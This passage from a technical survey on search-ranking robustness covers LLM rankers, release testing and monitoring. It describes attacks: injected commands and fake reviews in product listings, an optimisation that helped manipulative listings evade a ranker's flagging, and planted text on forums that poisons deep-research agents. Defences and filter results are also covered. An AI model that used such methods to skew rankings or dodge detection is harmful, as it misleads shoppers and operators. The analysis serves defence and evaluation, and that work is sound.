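The numbers depend on the pipeline's settings. Retrieval filtered out many listings partly because it returned only ten. An engine that reranks the top 250, as LinkedIn's does, would probably let more of them through. However, the listings contained only titles and descriptions, while real shops also use ratings and sales figures, which a seller can't change by editing text. The experiment also used only one model family and one shop's products.

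### Rewritten listings and the questionable label

Sellers can also try to raise a product's position in an LLM's ranking without giving the model instructions. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) paired 13,746 shopping requests, adapted from Reddit posts, with ten Amazon listings each. Five language models ranked the listings: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Another model rewrote one listing per request without seeing the request, and the researchers measured how many places the listing moved.

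Honest rewriting had small effects. When GPT-5 rewrote the listings from a one-sentence prompt, they rose by between 0.13 and 0.87 places on average, depending on the ranker. Most of fifteen hand-written style guides, such as "authoritative" or "advertisement", lowered the listings' rank when GPT-4.1 followed them. An automatic search for better rewriting prompts improved most of these results, but with GPT-5 as the ranker, no optimised prompt gained more than 0.11 places. The optimised prompts were similar, telling the rewriter to keep to the facts, use words that buyers search for and make the text easy to scan.

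Bagga and colleagues also prompted the rankers to demote manipulative listings and name any questionable ones. They used this prompt to test fourteen dishonest styles, including injected commands, invented reviews and fake awards. Styles that the rankers flagged more often tended to raise a listing's rank less. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks and usually moved those listings down, while more of them rose with Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama.

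The researchers then ran the automatic search to find styles that rank well without being flagged, starting from three manipulative styles and one ordinary one. Across the twenty combinations of style and ranker, the share of flagged listings fell by 60 percentage points and the average rank change improved by 2.2 places. The flag rate for a style full of superlatives fell from 100% to under 8%. With GPT-5 as the ranker, listings in that style lost 4.14 places before the search and gained 0.52 after it.

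Bagga and colleagues interpret this as a success for the defence, because the manipulative prompts had turned into instructions for neutral, factual prose. That reading is plausible, but an unflagged listing may still be false. A ranker given only the text can't check whether a toaster has a ten-year warranty. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites with the original listings and gave an average faithfulness score of 91 out of 100, but those rewrites came from the ordinary style, not the manipulative ones.

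### Defences before and inside the ranker

**Marking documents as data** means putting delimiters around each document and telling the model to ignore any instructions between them. This requires no training and adds few tokens. However, the delimiters are in the same text stream as everything else, so they work only if the model has learned to treat the text between them as data. The rankers in the 2025 and 2026 attacks already received their passages with identifying labels, but the labels did little to protect them. Qian and colleagues propose a stricter separation, with a privileged channel for the operator's prompt, but they didn't test it.

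Researchers have tested a related defence, the questionable-product clause in E-GEO. GPT-5 and Claude did much better with it than the rankers in the earlier attacks did without it. The models, documents and attack texts also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the clause alone.

**Filtering before ranking** uses a separate classifier to remove suspicious documents. Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made filters in their pipeline experiments. The most precise, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, has only 86 million parameters and never flagged a legitimate listing. Its F1 score was 95.6% on the fixed instruction but at most 0.5% on CORE-review and CORE-reason, the two most effective attacks in the full pipeline.

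After fine-tuning on altered and honest listings from 104 queries, the same filter averaged an F1 of 96.9% over all seven attacks in a test with equal numbers of altered and honest listings. With about nine honest listings for every altered one, F1 fell to 81.2%, and 29% of the flagged listings were honest.

These results imply the filter wrongly flags roughly 3% to 4% of honest listings. At 3%, an engine that checks ten candidates per search would remove at least one honest listing in about a quarter of searches, if the errors are independent. The filter was also trained on the seven attacks used to test it, and the ready-made filters' results suggest it could do much worse on unfamiliar attacks. An attacker can also keep rewriting a listing until it passes.

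**Training the ranker to separate instructions from content** is a form of adversarial training. The training documents contain injected instructions, and the target output is the ranking that would be correct without them. Qian and colleagues also suggest this, again without testing it. Results for language models outside ranking are discouraging. *SecInfer* (2025) reports that fine-tuning and preprocessing the input often have limited effect against strong optimised prompt injection attacks. It proposes using more computation for each answer instead, which would be difficult in a ranker that already has trouble finishing in time.

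**Using a conventional cross-encoder for the final order** keeps the model that follows instructions out of the last decision. Neither group tested this arrangement, so the argument for it is based on how cross-encoders work. If an LLM first cuts 100 candidates to ten, though, injected documents can take several of the ten places, and the cross-encoder can't bring back what the LLM discarded. A cross-encoder also has weaknesses, since a single added word can move a document several places, but that is a smaller risk than a model that puts the attacker's document first in over 90% of trials.

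An operator who wants to keep the LLM's better ranking could run both models and hold back any document that the LLM ranks far higher than the cross-encoder does. Some of those documents will be good answers that the cross-encoder ranked too low, so sending them to a slower check would be better than deleting them.

### Google's rule and the trouble with enforcing it

On May 15, 2026, Google extended the definition of spam in its search policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Gizmodo, the definition had not mentioned AI before. In its *Latest documentation updates*, Google calls the change a clarification that its spam policies apply to all of Search, including generated answers. The policies already prohibited manipulating rankings, so an instruction aimed at an LLM ranker would arguably have violated them before the change.

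Google detects violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy also forbids text that people can't easily see, such as white letters on a white background, so it covers injected instructions hidden from readers.

Visible text is harder to judge. On the day of the change, Google (2026) also published a guide for site owners on optimising pages for its generative features, so factual, well-organised product descriptions are acceptable, but instructions to the model are not. Much of the text that helped products in the pipeline and E-GEO experiments falls between the two, and the policy doesn't specify how much persuasion is allowed.

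Attackers can also manipulate results with text that contains no instruction, on websites they don't own. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report from the results. These agents repeatedly retrieve the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where outsiders can add text. In the experiments, with as few as 13 words planted on one such page, agents could retrieve the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic and cite it in 38% to 51% of reports.

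The trade publication Search Engine Journal notes that the researchers ran these attacks on three open-source agents in a simulation, not on Google's products. Google would still find such attacks hard to police, because a planted recommendation can read like an ordinary comment, and lowering the page's rank punishes the forum rather than the commenter. Zhang and colleagues found that removing all user-generated text stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and that lightweight anomaly detection didn't reliably find the planted text.

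Google began a spam update in June that covered the new wording, and Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) records another from August 18 to 21. Search Engine Journal reported in June that Google had not indicated how it would enforce the rule on generated answers. Without figures on how many violations Google finds or misses, an operator that passes pages from Google's results to its own language model can't assume they are free of injected instructions.

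## Testing before release and monitoring in service

Suppose a search team compares a new ranker with the current one. Common queries make up 90% of searches and rare ones 10%. A point is 0.01 of nDCG@10.

| Queries | Share of searches | Old ranker | New ranker | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0.500 | 0.520 | +2 |
| Rare | 10% | 0.400 | 0.250 | −15 |
| All | 100% | 0.490 | 0.493 | +0.3 |

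The average rises by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.3 points, so a team that looked only at the bottom row would release the new ranker. One search in ten would then lose more than a third of its ranking quality. Using the new ranker for common queries and keeping the old one for rare queries would instead raise the average by 1.8 points.

### Release tests by query group

A release test runs both rankers on the same queries and compares them within each group of queries. Testers usually group queries by frequency first, but definitions of the groups vary. Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, define head queries as the most popular queries that together make up 50% of searches, body queries as the next 25% and tail queries as the last 25%. Pinterest also separates queries with fewer than ten searches. Grouping by length, language and intent is also worthwhile, because misspellings probably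 harm short queries more and some retrievers do badly on particular types of question.

The team then sets a limit on the loss it will accept in any group, say two points. A group with too few queries can pass by chance. If the difference between the two rankers has a standard deviation of 30 points from query to query, 400 queries give a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so a measured change of zero doesn't rule out a loss of two. About 860 queries would reduce the margin to two points.

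Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Pinterest uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the groups by p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the rankers were equally good) and requires stronger evidence when there are more groups. If it flags only one of 20 groups, that group's p-value must be at most 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This suits a research report better than a release decision, where missing a real loss may do more harm than a false alarm. A team could instead skip the correction and label more queries in every group with a p-value below 0.05.

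The test set should also include altered copies of real queries. Li and colleagues recommend at least one change to letters, one rewording and one attack through documents, with separate results for each. A combined score would not show that a retriever handles misspellings well but synonyms badly.

Some failures are unacceptable even when the average score is good. A team can keep a list of fixed cases, each with a required result, and block the release if any case fails. The query "disregard" belongs on this list because of the AI Overviews fault. Other suitable cases are a correctly spelled product name that resembles a famous brand and a document with an injected instruction, which must not rank first. Language models can answer the same input differently, so one run per case isn't enough. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, and a set of 20 runs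 will miss it about 12% of the time.

### What BestIR collects

BestIR is a public collection of robustness datasets that Liu and colleagues released with their survey. It covers seven types of test.

| Kind of robustness | Type of test | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Basic datasets | Five standard collections to attack, including two versions of MS MARCO |
| Adversarial | Expansions | Three further query sets, with 43, 54 and 50 queries |
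| Adversarial | Ready-made datasets | Four datasets built for studying attacks and defences |
| Distribution shift | New collections | The 18 datasets of BEIR |
| Distribution shift | Updated collections | Four datasets whose documents arrive in batches |
| Distribution shift | Altered queries | Nine query sets, from 60 to about 41,000 queries |
| Distribution shift | New types of query | Two sets, with about 15,000 and 10,000 queries |

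The size of a query set does not reliably indicate how realistic it is. The smallest set of altered queries contains Zhuang and Zuccon's 60 real misspellings, while the largest uses their synthetic errors.

The updated collections are also less realistic than the name suggests. Liu et al. (2024), in an earlier version of the survey, describe one that simulates new documents in MS MARCO. Its builders drew 60% of the documents at random as the starting collection, then added four random batches of 10%. Later batches therefore resemble the first documents in language and subject. The dataset tests whether a model can take in new documents without forgetting old ones, but not whether it copes with new products or changing vocabulary. LongEval's dated snapshots are better for testing how a model handles those changes.

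BestIR is useful for comparing public models before choosing one, but it has no dataset for prompt injection and no separate test of variance across ordinary queries. A team could calculate that variance from the basic datasets. Newer retrievers may have seen some of BestIR's public data in training, and none of the data shows how often an operator's own users make each kind of error.

### A warning sign in the document vectors

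Testers can check a dense retriever without queries or relevance labels by computing the average similarity between its document vectors, the measure of crowding introduced earlier. Li and colleagues estimated this average from 100,000 random pairs for each retriever and collection.

Among seven retrievers, crowding was associated with losses from misspellings, as described earlier, and from other small changes to a query. On MS MARCO, its correlation with the drop rate was 0.97 for synonyms and 0.92 for swapped words. On Natural Questions, the correlation for synonyms was 0.85. For paraphrases, the correlation was significant only on HotpotQA. That result may be a coincidence, because the study examined 54 correlations, including those for two other measures of the models, and two or three would probably look significant by chance.

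Training the small Qwen3 retriever to reduce crowding by spreading out its vectors left its nDCG@10 on FiQA at 0.355 but did not make it consistently more robust. An operator can use average crowding to decide which retrievers need the closest testing, but a low average does not justify skipping the tests, especially if the developers trained the retriever to have one.

### Monitoring without relevance labels

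After release, the queries change every day and nobody has labelled the documents for them. Operators have to rely on indirect signals.

Clicks are plentiful but biased. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* that a result's position, its presentation and the user's attention all affect clicks, regardless of content quality. At Pinterest, a more personalised ranking can raise engagement while putting irrelevant items near the top. A missing click is also ambiguous, because the user may have found the answer in an excerpt or a generated summary.

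The reformulation rate is the share of searches that users follow with a reworded query. A rise often means that the results were poor, but people also reword a query after learning a better term from the first results. The rate is therefore most useful when compared with its usual level for the same group of queries.

The empty-result rate is a useful monitoring signal for keyword matching but not for dense retrieval. Every query vector has nearest neighbours, so a dense retriever without a similarity cutoff returns documents even for random letters. Adding such a retriever to a keyword engine could bring the rate close to zero without giving users more useful results.

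An operator can use query vectors to detect drift, a gradual change in what people search for, by sorting a reference month's vectors into clusters and tracking each cluster's share of traffic. Suppose three clusters had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and now have 40%, 30% and 30%. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 10%, so at least one query in ten would have to move to another cluster to restore the old shares. The operator should compare this figure with ordinary week-to-week variation. Both sets of vectors should also come from the same encoder, since a new one would change the vectors even if the queries stayed the same.

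Query drift doesn't always harm results. For example, a holiday shifts many searches to familiar gift queries that the engine handles well. A planted document or a faulty release can also ruin results without any change in the queries.

### Predicting which rankings are bad

Query-performance prediction estimates ranking quality for a single query without relevance labels. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two main methods for this on web queries, using LLM rankers that reordered BM25's top 100 passages.

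QPP-Gen, an earlier method, has a language model judge the relevance of each ranked passage and calculates the expected score from those judgements. The other method, self-consistency, has the ranker produce its usual ranking and then 20 more with some randomness. It measures how similar the top results are, with more weight on higher ranks. If the same passages keep appearing, the method predicts that the ranking is good.

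The table shows two measures of how accurately each method predicts nDCG@10. Rank correlation measures how well a method orders queries from worst to best, where 1 is a perfect order. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual scores across groups of queries with similar predictions.

| LLM ranker | QPP-Gen: correlation | Self-consistency: correlation | QPP-Gen: calibration error | Self-consistency: calibration error |
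|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

These correlations are too weak to rely on for single queries. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that the method correctly identifies which of two random queries has the worse results about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. QPP-Gen did better at predicting precision in the top ten, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.55. Asking the Qwen rankers to state their confidence worked badly because most of their answers were above 0.8 regardless of ranking quality, but training them to estimate their own scores helped.

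Self-consistency can also miss prompt injection. Guo and colleagues note that a ranker can make the same mistake every time. An injected instruction that succeeds in over 95% of runs would put the attacker's document first in nearly every sample, and the method would treat this as agreement. Their nDCG also counts only relevant passages among the 100 candidates, so it doesn't account for those that first-stage retrieval missed.

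According to *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (2025), the accuracy of query performance predictors depends mainly on the document collection, followed by the ranker. Using them to choose how to process each query brought only marginal gains. They may still be useful for estimating average performance over thousands of queries, where random errors largely cancel out, but an operator needs some human judgements to measure the systematic errors that remain.

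### PRECISE and the Hindi-English queries

Divekar and Majumder of Amazon faced this problem with a shopping application in India. Resellers use it to buy products, mostly cheap clothing and electronics, for customers in smaller cities who are not used to shopping online. Many queries are in Hinglish, which here means Hindi words in Latin script, often mixed with English. The share of grammatical English queries fell sharply from common queries to rare ones.

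The team used two versions of a system in which Claude 3 Sonnet rewrote queries in advance. The first translated Hinglish into English and corrected errors. The second also kept Indian terms such as "kurti" and "salwar kameez", which sellers use in product listings, and applied word-by-word correction rules to queries without a stored rewrite. Both covered head and body queries. The team left out the tail because it contained several million queries, most of them searched only once, and the Diwali sale was approaching.

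The application had no staff for labelling relevance, only a few days of engineers' time. Language-model judgements were plentiful but biased. PRECISE combines the two with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected score = LLM average on all queries + (human average on a sample − LLM average on that sample)

Suppose the LLM gives an average precision of 0.80 overall. On the sample that people also checked, the LLM's average is 0.82 and the human average is 0.75. The LLM overrates results by 0.07 on that sample, so the corrected overall score is 0.80 − 0.07 = 0.73. This is lower than the human average because the LLM's scores suggest that the sample was slightly easier than the rest.

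The method reduces random error if the LLM's mistakes vary less than the human scores do. For example, if the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 across 100 queries, their average has a standard error of 0.04. If the difference between human and LLM scores has a standard deviation of 0.20, the corrected score has a standard error of about 0.02 with several thousand unlabelled queries. PRECISE also multiplies both LLM averages by a weight λ between 0 and 1, which was set to 0.95 in the application. When λ is 0, only the human scores count.

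The LLM judges each product separately, but precision is calculated over the whole list. PRECISE therefore weights every possible combination of relevant and irrelevant products by its probability. With four results, there are 16 combinations. For precision, this gives the same answer as averaging the four probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected precision is 0.65 either way. The combinations matter for measures such as reciprocal rank, where one product's contribution depends on the others.

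On a public shopping dataset, 30 human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding 300 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet lowered it to 3.45, about the same as labelling 20 more queries by hand. More LLM judgements didn't lower the error further. For 60,000 queries, the paper gives a standard error of 3.50 in one table and 4.45 in another, and the second figure would mean no improvement over the 30 human-labelled queries alone.

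For the application, domain experts spent two hours judging the top four results for 100 body queries, and Claude judged another 8,400. The table gives precision in percent, counting partly relevant products as irrelevant. A random baseline disguises the true levels, so only comparisons between versions are meaningful.

| Estimate | Original queries | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
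| Humans only | 61.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| LLM only | 74.9 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| PRECISE | 55.3 | 60.3 | 59.4 |

PRECISE rated rewritten queries above the originals, and the live test confirmed this. There is much weaker evidence that it could choose between the two versions of the rewriting. The paper says that its estimates correctly predicted the first version's win, but also that the second version initially looked better offline. Across six comparisons, which used one, two or four results and a strict or loose definition of relevance, PRECISE put each version ahead three times, never by more than 0.9 points. On human judgements alone, the first version scored higher in all six.

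The live test compared both versions with the original queries.

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Daily sales | +4.07% | +1.74% |
| Click-through rate, all rewritten queries | +5.71% | +4.26% |
| Click-through rate, Hinglish queries | +0.77% | −1.54% |
| Clicks per query session, Hinglish queries | +4.06% | −2.59% |

The second version raised clicks overall but lowered them on Hinglish queries, which were a main reason for the project, so the average hid a loss. Divekar and Majumder conclude that basic translation can work better than preserving cultural terms. But the second version also added the correction rules, which may have caused the loss. The paper gives no margins of error for the live results.

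PRECISE can also hide such a loss. Suppose the LLM overrates the 10% of queries that are in Hinglish by 0.25 and the rest by 0.05. Its average error is 0.07, as in the earlier example, but subtracting 0.07 from the Hinglish score still leaves it 0.18 too high. Each group that matters therefore needs its own human-labelled sample.

### A/B tests and rare queries

An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new ranker and compares the two groups over the same period. Seasonal changes affect both groups alike. The smallest relative change that a test can reliably detect is approximately

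2.8 × √(2σ² / n) / μ

where μ is the average score, σ its standard deviation across queries and n the number of queries per group. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

Pinterest measures relevance as well as clicks in these tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 human labels to grade the relevance of images and their text from 1 to 5. It matched human grades in 82.9% of cases. Its scores for US queries were slightly too high on average, but this error almost vanished in comparisons of two rankings for the same query because it affected both. In France, Germany and Brazil, the errors in these comparisons varied roughly four to five times as widely, so small changes are harder to detect there.

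An LLM relevance judge isn't independent of the systems it tests. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which text inserted into documents caused LLM judges to misjudge relevance. An injected instruction could therefore cause errors in both the ranker and the model that grades it.

Low-cost labels allowed Pinterest to use larger samples and to fix the share of queries from each combination of subject and popularity. A simple random sample may happen to contain too many easy fashion queries, and fixed shares remove this source of noise. With 2,000 queries, fixed shares cut the standard deviation from 0.184 to 0.096. The smallest detectable change fell from 1.3–1.5% to at most 0.25%.

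Pinterest compares only queries that occur in both user groups. The paper describes this as a deliberate restriction and not a bias towards popular queries, but it leaves out the rarest queries, because a query that only one person types during the test can't occur in both groups.

Live measures such as clicks need even more traffic. If users click on 10% of searches, detecting a 2% relative change in that rate takes about 353,000 searches per test group. An engine with a million searches a day, split evenly between two groups, collects that many in under a day. A language or subject with 1% of the traffic gets only 5,000 searches per group per day, so the test takes 71 days, by which time the queries and documents may have changed. A 10% relative loss would be detectable within three days, so short tests can catch only large failures in low-traffic languages and subjects.

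### Interleaving, gradual release and rollback

Interleaving needs less traffic because every user sees results from both rankers. The engine merges their results into one list, for example by taking each ranker's best remaining result in turn, with a random choice of which goes first. It then credits each click or purchase to the ranker that supplied the result.

*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports that interleaving was about 50 times as fast as A/B testing. In 29 pairs of tests, the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time and disagreed in about five cases. Interleaving was misleading for a ranker that optimised the whole set of results. It showed a significant loss, while the A/B test found no change in bookings, probably because merging two rankers' results breaks up the set. Interleaving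 is therefore better for screening candidates than for the final decision, and it can't test a generated summary that appears above the list.

Gradual release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. The operator might first run the new ranker on live queries without showing its results, then serve 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. At 1% of a million daily searches, a fault that affects one query in a thousand appears about ten times a day. The early steps can therefore reveal crashes, slow responses and gross errors, but they seldom reveal a moderate loss of ranking quality on rare queries.

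The team needs to set a stopping rule for each step in advance, such as stopping if the reformulation rate in any language exceeds a certain level. Checking the figures every day makes a false alarm more likely, but returning to the old ranker needlessly usually causes only a delay.

Rollback, or returning to the old version, is simple for a reranker because the engine only has to call the previous model. Rolling back a dense retriever is harder because new query vectors don't match old document vectors. The operator has to keep both encoders and both indexes, and add each new document to both indexes until the release is complete. If the release also changed the query rewriter, the operator has to restore the old rewriter's stored rewrites too, or the old ranker will keep receiving queries rewritten by the new version.
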